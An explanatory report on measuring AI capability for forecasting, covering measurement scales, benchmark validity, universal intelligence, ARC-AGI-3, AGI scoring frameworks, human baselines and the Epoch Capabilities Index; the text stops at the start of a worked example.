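# How the capability of AI systems is measured, and why the choice of measure limits comparisons between forecasts

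## What a forecast of AI capability has to measure

AI forecasters try to predict when AI systems will be able to do particular things, such as write all of a company's software or match the best human scientists. Published predictions differ by years and sometimes decades, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast the technology will advance and partly because they measure it in different ways. AI capability has no agreed unit like the kelvin for temperature or the metre for length, so each forecaster picks some number to stand in for it.

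During training, computers adjust the numbers inside an AI system over many examples or practice tasks until it performs better. Developers count the computation used in training (the "compute") in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

A quantitative forecast of AI progress has three parts. The driver is what the forecaster expects capability to rise with, which may be calendar time, money or compute. The capability measure expresses how able the systems are as a number. The threshold is the value of that measure at which the forecaster judges that the event of interest has happened. A forecasting model is a procedure that combines the three to produce a date.

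Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give an unusually simple example in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI system good enough that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The driver is calendar time, and the measure is coding uplift minus one. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, so subtracting one makes no help count as zero. In the version published by their organisation, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo puts present uplift at 2x, assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and sets the threshold at 20x. Going from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028.

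Other forecasts make these three choices differently. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a forecast that extrapolates the revenue of frontier AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, until it reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. An older approach measures computing power and bases its threshold on the human brain. Hans Moravec used this approach in 1988 to predict that machines would reach general human-level intelligence in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain, and arrived at a median date of 2050.

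The threshold is often the weakest of the three parts. Nobody knows how much revenue would indicate human-level AI. Time horizon has the same problem. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the standard figures, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say they do not know which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer uplift partly because its threshold is easier to place, even though time horizon is easier to measure.

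### Order, intervals and ratios

A forecaster also has to know how much arithmetic the chosen measure will bear. The standard vocabulary comes from a Harvard psychologist, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, who sorted scales by what one may do to the numbers without spoiling them. On an ordinal scale only the order carries information, so any change that preserves the order is harmless. On an interval scale equal differences mean equal amounts, and one may change the unit and move the zero but do nothing else. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, which leaves only the unit free. (Stevens had a fourth type, the nominal scale, for numbers that serve as mere labels.)

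Temperature can illustrate each type of scale. Ranking basins of water by touch gives an ordinal scale. Celsius is an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, so the ratio of the two temperatures in Kelvin, about 1.04, is meaningful.

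*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the classification to AI. Perrier calls the interval entry in the table below hypothetical. It relies on item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of questions together.

| Scale | Temperature | AI example | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Warmer or colder to the touch | Place on a leaderboard | Which system is better? |
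| Interval | Celsius | Capability score from item response theory | Is progress speeding up? |
| Ratio | Kelvin | Training time, energy use | Is this twice as much? |

A measure that only ranks AI systems is enough to show that one is better than another. Showing that progress is speeding up requires comparing the latest gain with the one before it, so the measure must also capture the size of each gain. The same is true of a claim that progress has become "twice as fast". The measure doesn't need a true zero, because the claim compares two gains. For example, a city that warms twice as fast in one decade as in the previous one does so in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, even though the two scales have different zeros.

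Such a claim can now change forecasts substantially. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that the company is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Largely because of that estimate, all of the update's contributors came to expect that an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them had given even odds of that happening before 2029.

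Part of the evidence for the doubling comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 has been about double the earlier pace. This comparison is reliable only to the extent that equal intervals on the index represent equal gains in capability. METR also had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the conclusion depends on the index.

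The position of a scale's zero can matter as much as the size of the gaps between its values. Suppose that coding uplift was 1.5x five months ago and is 2x today, which fits Kokotajlo's figures. Uplift minus one has doubled, from 0.5 to 1, and if it keeps doubling every five months, uplift will reach the 20x threshold in 21 months. A forecaster who tracks uplift itself sees growth of a third over the same five months, and at that pace the threshold is 40 months away. Both forecasters use the same record, driver and threshold, and both assume exponential growth, so the difference comes from where each puts the zero.

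Stevens wrote that intelligence tests give ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. The 1959 version of his classification, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as examples of ordinal scales and standard scores as examples of interval scales, with a question mark beside the standard scores. A raw score is an exact count, so twenty right answers are twice as many as ten, but the ability behind them may not have doubled.

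Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), complained that people were again using the classification to decide which statistics a computer package should permit, without answering the objections statisticians had raised from the start. Michell (1997) objected instead to Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals by a rule. In his view, this definition let psychologists skip the scientific task of finding out whether the attribute they study is quantitative at all.

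Forecasters can accept the first criticism without much loss. Stevens himself saw no good reason to ban averages of ordinal data, since they often give useful results. Michell's point is harder to set aside, because a smooth curve can fit capability scores well whether or not capability comes in equal units.

### One record, three shapes

Suppose that a developer releases three AI systems a year apart, and that they score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same benchmark. Besides the raw score there are two other standard ways to write down each result. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 73% becomes 0.73 / 0.27, or 2.7. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. (The exact second and third scores are 73.1% and 88.1%, which makes the other columns come out even.)

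| System | Score | Log-odds | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 73% | 1 | 2.7 |
| Third | 88% | 2 | 7.4 |

In raw score, the second system gained 23 points and the third gained 15, so progress is slowing. In log-odds, each gained 1, so progress is steady. In odds, the gains were 1.7 and 4.7, so progress is accelerating. The systems are in the same order in all three columns, and anyone can compute each column from the others. More testing of these systems on this benchmark would not show in which column equal differences represent equal gains in capability.

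Each column has a reasonable use. A firm that earns a fixed sum for every completed task cares about the raw score. Someone who has to clean up after failures may care more about the odds, because the third system succeeds about seven times for each failure, while the first succeeds only once. Log-odds suit a statistician who thinks the ceiling at 100% makes later gains look smaller.

The choice of scale starts to matter when someone extrapolates. A forecaster who works in log-odds adds 1 a year and expects the fourth system to score 95%. A forecaster who works in raw points sees that the gain fell by 8, expects it to fall by 8 again, and also predicts 95%. The fourth system's result therefore won't help to choose between the two methods, but their later predictions differ. The log-odds forecast rises to 98% and then 99%, while the raw-point forecast starts to fall. If the threshold for some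 event is a score of 99%, the first forecaster expects the sixth system to reach it, and the second expects that no system will.

The odds column restates the log-odds forecast. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so "steady" and "accelerating" describe the same prediction. Some disagreements about the shape of AI progress are likewise only differences in description. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that papers describe computers' improvement at chess as only linear because their Elo ratings rise along a straight line. An Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by those odds.

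Ord looks for properties of growth that survive a change of measure, and finds few. Faster-than-exponential growth can disappear when one takes logarithms. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date survives that step, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But it does not survive a change to a measure with a ceiling. If an AI system's average working time between mistakes goes to infinity, the share of answers it gets right only rises to 100%.

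Judgments about whether time horizon grows faster than exponentially can move a forecast by decades. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) highlights one setting in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model that controls this. Changing it could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

### From a score to what people care about

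So far this report has treated benchmark scores as a measure of capability without arguing for it. That inference takes two steps, first from the score to the ability the test exercises, then from that ability to whatever people wanted to know about. A written driving test works the same way. The marks are evidence of how well a candidate knows the rules of the road, and knowing the rules is some evidence of safe driving.

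A benchmark score can be misleading even about the ability it is meant to test, because the system may have been trained on the test questions or the answer key may contain mistakes. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, even though problems like these are a reason to distinguish the two.

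Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to benchmarks by separating the phenomenon being measured from the task and the scoring rule. The GSM8K benchmark, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to solve grade-school math word problems, and its scoring rule counts an answer as right if it matches the key exactly. Anyone who uses GSM8K to measure reasoning in general has to justify the link between those word problems and that broader ability.

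Benchmark designers often give no evidence that their tests measure what they are meant to measure, a property called construct validity. Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models from leading conferences and found that only 53% of the articles offered any such evidence. Most articles defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review ends with papers from 2024, so it misses the newest tests, but forecasters who want a long record of progress still have to rely on benchmarks from that period.

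There is also no settled way to establish validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes three influential accounts of validity in the philosophy of psychology. It favours one in which researchers start with a theory of how an ability such as reasoning should relate to other abilities, then check whether scores on different tests correlate as the theory predicts.

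Even a weak correlation between test scores and capability is enough to judge which of two AI systems is probably more capable. Similarly, if scores on a written driving test correlate with safe driving at all, the person with the higher score is more likely to be the safer driver. Judging how fast capability is improving requires much more, because each step in the inference from scores to capability has to preserve the relative sizes of the differences, and even a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that.

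In November 2026, the commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with the lengths of task that AI systems complete in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If that gap were constant, real work would trail the benchmark by a little over five doublings, and a forecaster could correct for it by predicting a later date. Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, time horizons are growing more slowly in real work than on the benchmark, and a fixed delay would not correct the forecast.

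A forecaster who distrusts one measure of capability can switch to another, and many have. But forecasting models that use different measures are hard to compare. A model that predicts revenue and one that predicts benchmark scores can each fit its own past data closely, but the first has errors in dollars and the second in percentage points, so the errors alone can't show which model is better.

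## Putting humans and machines on one scale

Many forecasts use human performance as a threshold. For example, they predict when AI will match the best human researchers. Such a threshold would be easiest to place on a single scale that measured both people and AI systems.

IQ doesn't extend well to machines because a score gives someone's position relative to other people. Test publishers adjust the results so that the average is 100 and, in the United States, the standard deviation is usually 15. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, pointed out that some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and that technical progress would keep changing any comparison group of machines. They proposed a measure that doesn't depend on how other agents perform. An agent is anything that acts to reach a goal, such as a person, a dog or a computer program.

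### A definition for any agent

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They treat every environment as a kind of game. On each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, earning a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and may change the guess.

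The measure adds up the agent's performance over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1 |
| μ | One environment |
| E | All environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
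| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ |
| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. It halves with every extra bit in the environment's description, so an environment described in 10 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one described in 20.

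There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all be given equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Human intelligence tests rely on the same principle. If a question asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the accepted answer is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and gives 58 for k = 5. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

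The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can do only one thing. A crude program that records which actions led to rewards after each observation scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how high a person would score. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

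Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no procedure can compute K for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one, and some of those may run forever without anyone being able to tell whether they will ever produce the right output. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) note that the measure is computable only asymptotically, so it is hard to turn into a practical test. The measure can still be useful as a definition. Legg and Hutter compare it to the definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern.

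A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on the "reference machine" that runs it. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. Legg and Hutter treat this limit as a strength of K. But K is an exponent in their formula, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

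Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and agent B does the reverse. On one reference machine, the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game takes 6, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. A scores 0.114 and B scores 0.027. On another machine, the card game takes 3 bits and the maze takes 6, so the two scores swap, although neither agent has changed.

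*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes, given a suitable reference machine. The paper also shows that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another. The proof uses a machine that gives nearly all the weight to one environment, in which AIXI's first move leads to no reward ever again and any other first move leads to full reward forever.

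Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural. Agreeing on a natural machine would solve the problem, but no one has found a satisfactory way to define one. Requiring that a machine have a short translation to some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen.

This makes universal intelligence a weaker scale than it appears. Changing the reference machine can reverse the order of the scores, so until people agree on a machine, the formula doesn't give even an ordinal scale. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, or odds to log-odds, doesn't change the order.

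### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Good performance at a task shows that a system has the skill, but the system may have needed an enormous amount of practice, or programmers may have built the skill in. The definition therefore takes account of "scope, generalization difficulty, priors, and experience" (quoted in *On a measure of intelligence*, 2024). Roughly, these are the range of tasks, how far new tasks differ from familiar ones, what the system knew at the start, and how much practice it has had. If two people with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first is the more efficient learner.

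The ARC-AGI tests put this idea into practice. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with several competing definitions.) The tests' designers look for tasks that people find easy and that a machine can't solve by memorisation or by trying every possibility. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles. The current one, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must find out what each action does and how to win.

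*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs to solve a game the first time they see it. An AI system beats the test if it is at least as efficient as people, on average, over a set of private games. The designers acknowledge that they could have counted other resources, such as time or computation. Counting only actions applies equally to people and machines, but it ignores the thinking between actions, so an AI system that spends thousands of dollars of computing on its moves can get the same score as one that spends very little.

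*Tycho* (2026) reports that frontier AI systems scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026, while humans scored 100%. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9%. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels. But the result depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects an AI system to the game. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar gaps for later results.

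| AI system | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard harness, the AI system carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a game in which no leading AI system had got past the first level with the official harness. With both settings on, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

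Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare different developers' systems on equal terms, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it with 81.2%. The harness that preserves reasoning seems fairer for comparing systems with people, because a human player remembers what they were thinking a minute ago without writing it down.

ARC-AGI-3 is now of little use for tracking further progress among the best AI systems. Two systems scored 100 on its 25 public games, one with 6,641 actions and the other with 6,147, so the score no longer distinguishes between them. Scores rose from almost zero to almost 100 in under six months, which left forecasters little time to estimate a rate of progress. The organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas as well as apply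 known ones.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a high score on ARC-AGI may reflect aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle more than general intelligence. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by the September result but did not accept it as proof of AGI, and expected the system to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The test can still provide good evidence about how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games. Using it to support a claim of general intelligence also requires evidence that systems that learn these games efficiently are efficient at learning other tasks.

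### Whether human tests carry over to machines

Psychologists have that kind of evidence for people. Someone who does well on one test of mental ability tends to do well on others, even when the tests look different, so a psychologist can learn something about a child's prospects at school from puzzles about shapes. Legg and Hutter note that standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing, give stable results over time and predict academic performance.

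Psychologists summarise the pattern with a general factor, usually written *g*. In the simplest version, a person's score on each test is *g* multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a part specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and all scores are in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 have a correlation of 0.56. Factor analysis works backwards from a table of correlations to estimate the loadings that would produce it.

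The general factor describes how people differ from one another. AI systems' scores on different benchmarks also correlate, but that correlation comes from differences among AI systems, and the factor behind it may not be the same ability.

To compare two groups on one test, a researcher needs measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. A mathematics test in English lacks this property if some candidates can't read English well, because two equally good mathematicians may get different scores.

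Invariance can fail even between groups of people. Alfred Binet developed the first modern intelligence test in France in 1905. Lewis Terman had to revise it for use in the United States, partly because the norms for French children of each age didn't fit American children. David Wechsler later added non-verbal problems because he thought Binet's tests put deaf people and non-native speakers at a disadvantage.

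The same test score can mean different things for a person and a machine. Some intelligence tests ask people to remember a list of digits. People who remember more digits also tend to reason better, so their scores are also evidence of how well they reason. A simple computer program can store a million digits but cannot reason at all, so its perfect score correctly measures its memory but is not evidence of reasoning.

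Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, nevertheless start from human tests. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as a hierarchy, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

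Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as motor skills and divide the rest into ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of an overall AGI score. They describe tasks rather than providing a fixed set of questions, and anyone can check by hand whether an AI system can do them. They scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
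| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's profile is very uneven. It gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, which in a person would mean severe amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues present this unevenness as one of their main findings, and it is more informative than the total score.

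Among people, abilities tend to rise and fall together, so changing their weights makes little difference to who comes out ahead. When abilities don't move together, the weights can decide the result. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but the total then depends on where the boundaries between abilities are drawn. If storing and retrieving long-term memories counted as one ability instead of two, with GPT-5 getting the average of its two marks, its total would rise from 57% to 61%. The human data don't determine how much each ability should count towards AGI. Legg and Hutter had the same difficulty with their environments, and called the weighting of different areas a fundamental problem.

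A related objection is that an average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. An office assistant who writes superbly but forgets everything overnight isn't equivalent to one who is moderately good at both writing and remembering. One alternative is to multiply the ten marks, so that a zero in any area makes the total zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, and the measure would show no progress between them.

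The difference is important for forecasting. The total rose by 30 percentage points in about two years. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach 100% in 2028. But three of the ten marks, two for long-term memory and one for speed, did not rise. If each ability continued on its own trend, the other seven would eventually reach 10% and the total would stop at 77%, so this method gives no date for reaching 100%. Two data points are too few to support either forecast, and developers may well solve the memory problem.

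Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the score isn't meant to predict automation or economic effects directly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the further issue that their definition doesn't make clear whether an AI system only has to perform tasks when someone prompts it or must also set its own goals. The same issue applies to Chollet's definition.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

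*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about invariance, from people and AI systems answering the same questions. The exam has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. Typical tasks are counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, or reading the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the underlying task.

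The researchers compared average accuracy across types of question, using the 315 original questions that people had tried, from which they later chose the 136 for the exam. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions, with 76% correct, and best on questions about images, with 84%. The 18 AI systems that took the final exam did best on the mathematical and rule-following questions, with 98%, and worst on images, with 83%. Across 19 narrower types of question, the rank correlation between human and AI accuracy was −0.64, so AI systems generally did better on the types that people did worse on.

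The reversal is strong evidence that the exam doesn't measure one ability in the same way for both groups, because if it did, the same types of question should be hard for both. But the way the researchers chose the questions may exaggerate the reversal. A question qualified only if at least one of five AI systems got it wrong in four tries. An arithmetic question that a good AI system fails may also have to be tiring for people, while a vision question may need only a picture of overlapping keys. The researchers also warn that the two sets of questions differ, so only the order of the types is comparable.

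The exam also tests how reliably AI systems get easy questions right. On a single try, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often an AI system would get every answer right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. On this stricter measure, the top five averaged 86%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92%.

A drop is inevitable because a single mistake in sixteen tries means failing the whole family. If an AI system had a 97% chance of success on every try, and each try were independent, it would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because an AI system often fails the same question repeatedly and gets the others right every time. On average across the 18 systems, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a system never got right, and half from questions on which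 its answers varied.

The scoring rule changes how far apart two AI systems appear to be. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. (A few refusals to answer account for 4.4 points of Claude's shortfall.) The smaller gap matters more to someone who asks a question once and checks the answer, and the larger one matters more to a company that wants to run a process thousands of times without supervision. A forecaster predicting when AI systems will do some job has to decide which of these uses the job resembles.

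The exam doesn't establish that people are more reliable than AI systems on easy tasks. The human participants answered only the original questions, and no one answered the same question twice. On the questions in the final exam, they were right 91% of the time. If a person had an independent 91% chance of answering each of the four questions in a family correctly, they would get all four right only 69% of the time, even with one try at each. Real people may be more consistent than this, but only a repeated test would show it.

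### Which people set the standard

That 91%, the accuracy of an average participant, is one possible definition of human level on the exam, and 12 of the 18 AI systems exceeded it on a single try. Another definition is the accuracy of the answer that most people give. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers kept only the questions that at least three of them got right, so a majority vote would score 100%. None of the AI systems reached that. The choice of definition therefore determines whether most of these AI systems count as better than humans at easy questions or none do.

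The number of participants also matters. If 80% of people can answer a question, there is about an 18% chance that fewer than three of four participants get it right, and the researchers would drop it. A question that only 60% of people can answer has a 48% chance of staying in. Some questions therefore stay in the exam because the participants happened to do well on them, and a new group would probably score a little below 91%. The average was 80% over all 315 original questions, before the researchers removed those that were faulty or that people found hard.

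Comparisons between machines and people also depend on which people are tested. *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (2021) recommends testing adults who share a first language. According to the protocol, if the group is too broad, there may be few questions that most members can answer, simply because they speak different languages. If it is too narrow, the test may include questions that rely on obscure cultural knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher standard, that of a well-educated adult, but explicitly do not require the combined knowledge of all such adults. METR's time horizons are based on how long skilled people take to complete tasks.

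ARC Prize uses two human standards for the same test, ARC-AGI-3. It says that humans can solve all of the games, which doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every one. For its finding about GPT-6 Astra's efficiency, it compares the model with the median person tested. About half of the people tested on a level did at least as well as the median, so an AI system can beat this standard and still be less efficient than many of them.

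Working conditions can affect the result as much as the choice of participants. Kelly and colleagues let participants work at their own pace with pen and paper, but banned calculators, web search, and copying and pasting. The AI systems had no external tools either, so the conditions were roughly equal, but they were unlike ordinary life. One question asked for the capital letters in a sentence, and three out of four people left one out or added one. Most of them could have avoided the mistake by using a computer. If the aim is to predict when AI systems will replace office workers, the relevant comparison is with workers who have their usual software.

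Payment affects how hard people try. A fixed sum for each answer gives them a reason to hurry, and a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to check their work. Users of AI systems can choose how much reasoning the system does before it answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, raising Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to maximum effort increased its score on the stricter measure from 35% to 68%. Comparing an AI system at maximum effort with people who were rushing would favour the AI system.

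Researchers often pay too little attention to these choices. Wei and colleagues (2025) examined 115 human baselines, the human results used for comparison with AI systems, and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure the difference between human and AI performance reliably. A poorly documented baseline makes the threshold for human-level performance uncertain, so forecasters who agree on an AI system's score may still disagree about whether it has reached that threshold.

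## Combining many benchmarks into one score

A forecaster who doesn't need a comparison with people can build a scale from AI systems' scores alone. Testers have published many benchmark scores, and one number for each system might summarise them well enough to show a trend.

No single benchmark can show that trend for long, because each has a floor and a ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that two early OpenAI systems, GPT and GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The much later o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The floor is not always 0%, since guessing gets 25% on questions with four options, and errors in the answer key can put the ceiling below 100%. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to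 saturate within one to three years, after which the best systems all score about the same. ARC-AGI-3 saturated in less than six months. Measuring progress over a longer period therefore requires switching from one benchmark to another, perhaps several times.

Averaging each system's scores doesn't give a fair comparison, because systems are tested on different benchmarks and some benchmarks are harder than others. Similarly, a student who gets 70% on an easy exam may know less than one who gets 60% on a hard exam. Item response theory grew out of educational testing, partly to compare such students.

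### From a patchy table to a scale

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind applied a version of this theory to AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach with data that Epoch keeps up to date.

The index is built from a table with a row for each AI system and a column for each benchmark. In the 2025 paper, the table covered 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of its 6,802 cells, about a fifth, held a score. The researchers left out any system with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which use a consistent set-up. Others came from outside sources that connect AI systems to the tasks in different ways, which can change a score a great deal, as ARC-AGI-3 showed. The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 AI systems, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

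One equation connects every score in the table to the quantities that the researchers want to know:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m and b | An AI system and a benchmark |
| C_m | The system's capability, which becomes its ECI score |
| D_b | The benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability |
| α_b | The benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability passes its difficulty |
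| σ | The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 |

The logistic function turns log-odds back into percentages, so values of 0, 1 and 2 become 50%, 73% and 88%. The equation therefore assumes that the log-odds of a system's score equal the slope multiplied by the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

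Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of the same difficulty (145.4 ECI points). WeirdML tests whether AI systems can write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and ARC-AGI is the family of visual puzzles described earlier.

| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| At ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| At ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
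| At ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates systems near its own difficulty more sharply, but it is useful over a much shorter stretch of the scale.

Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly. In the original version, a computer chose all their values together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the equation's scores and the real ones, plus a mild penalty for extreme values. There were 255 unknowns (one for each system and two for each benchmark) and about five scores per unknown. The calculation didn't use release dates, developers or training compute, so any pattern over time in the results comes from the scores.

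### A small example

A case with three systems and two benchmarks is small enough to solve by hand. System Z took only the hard benchmark.

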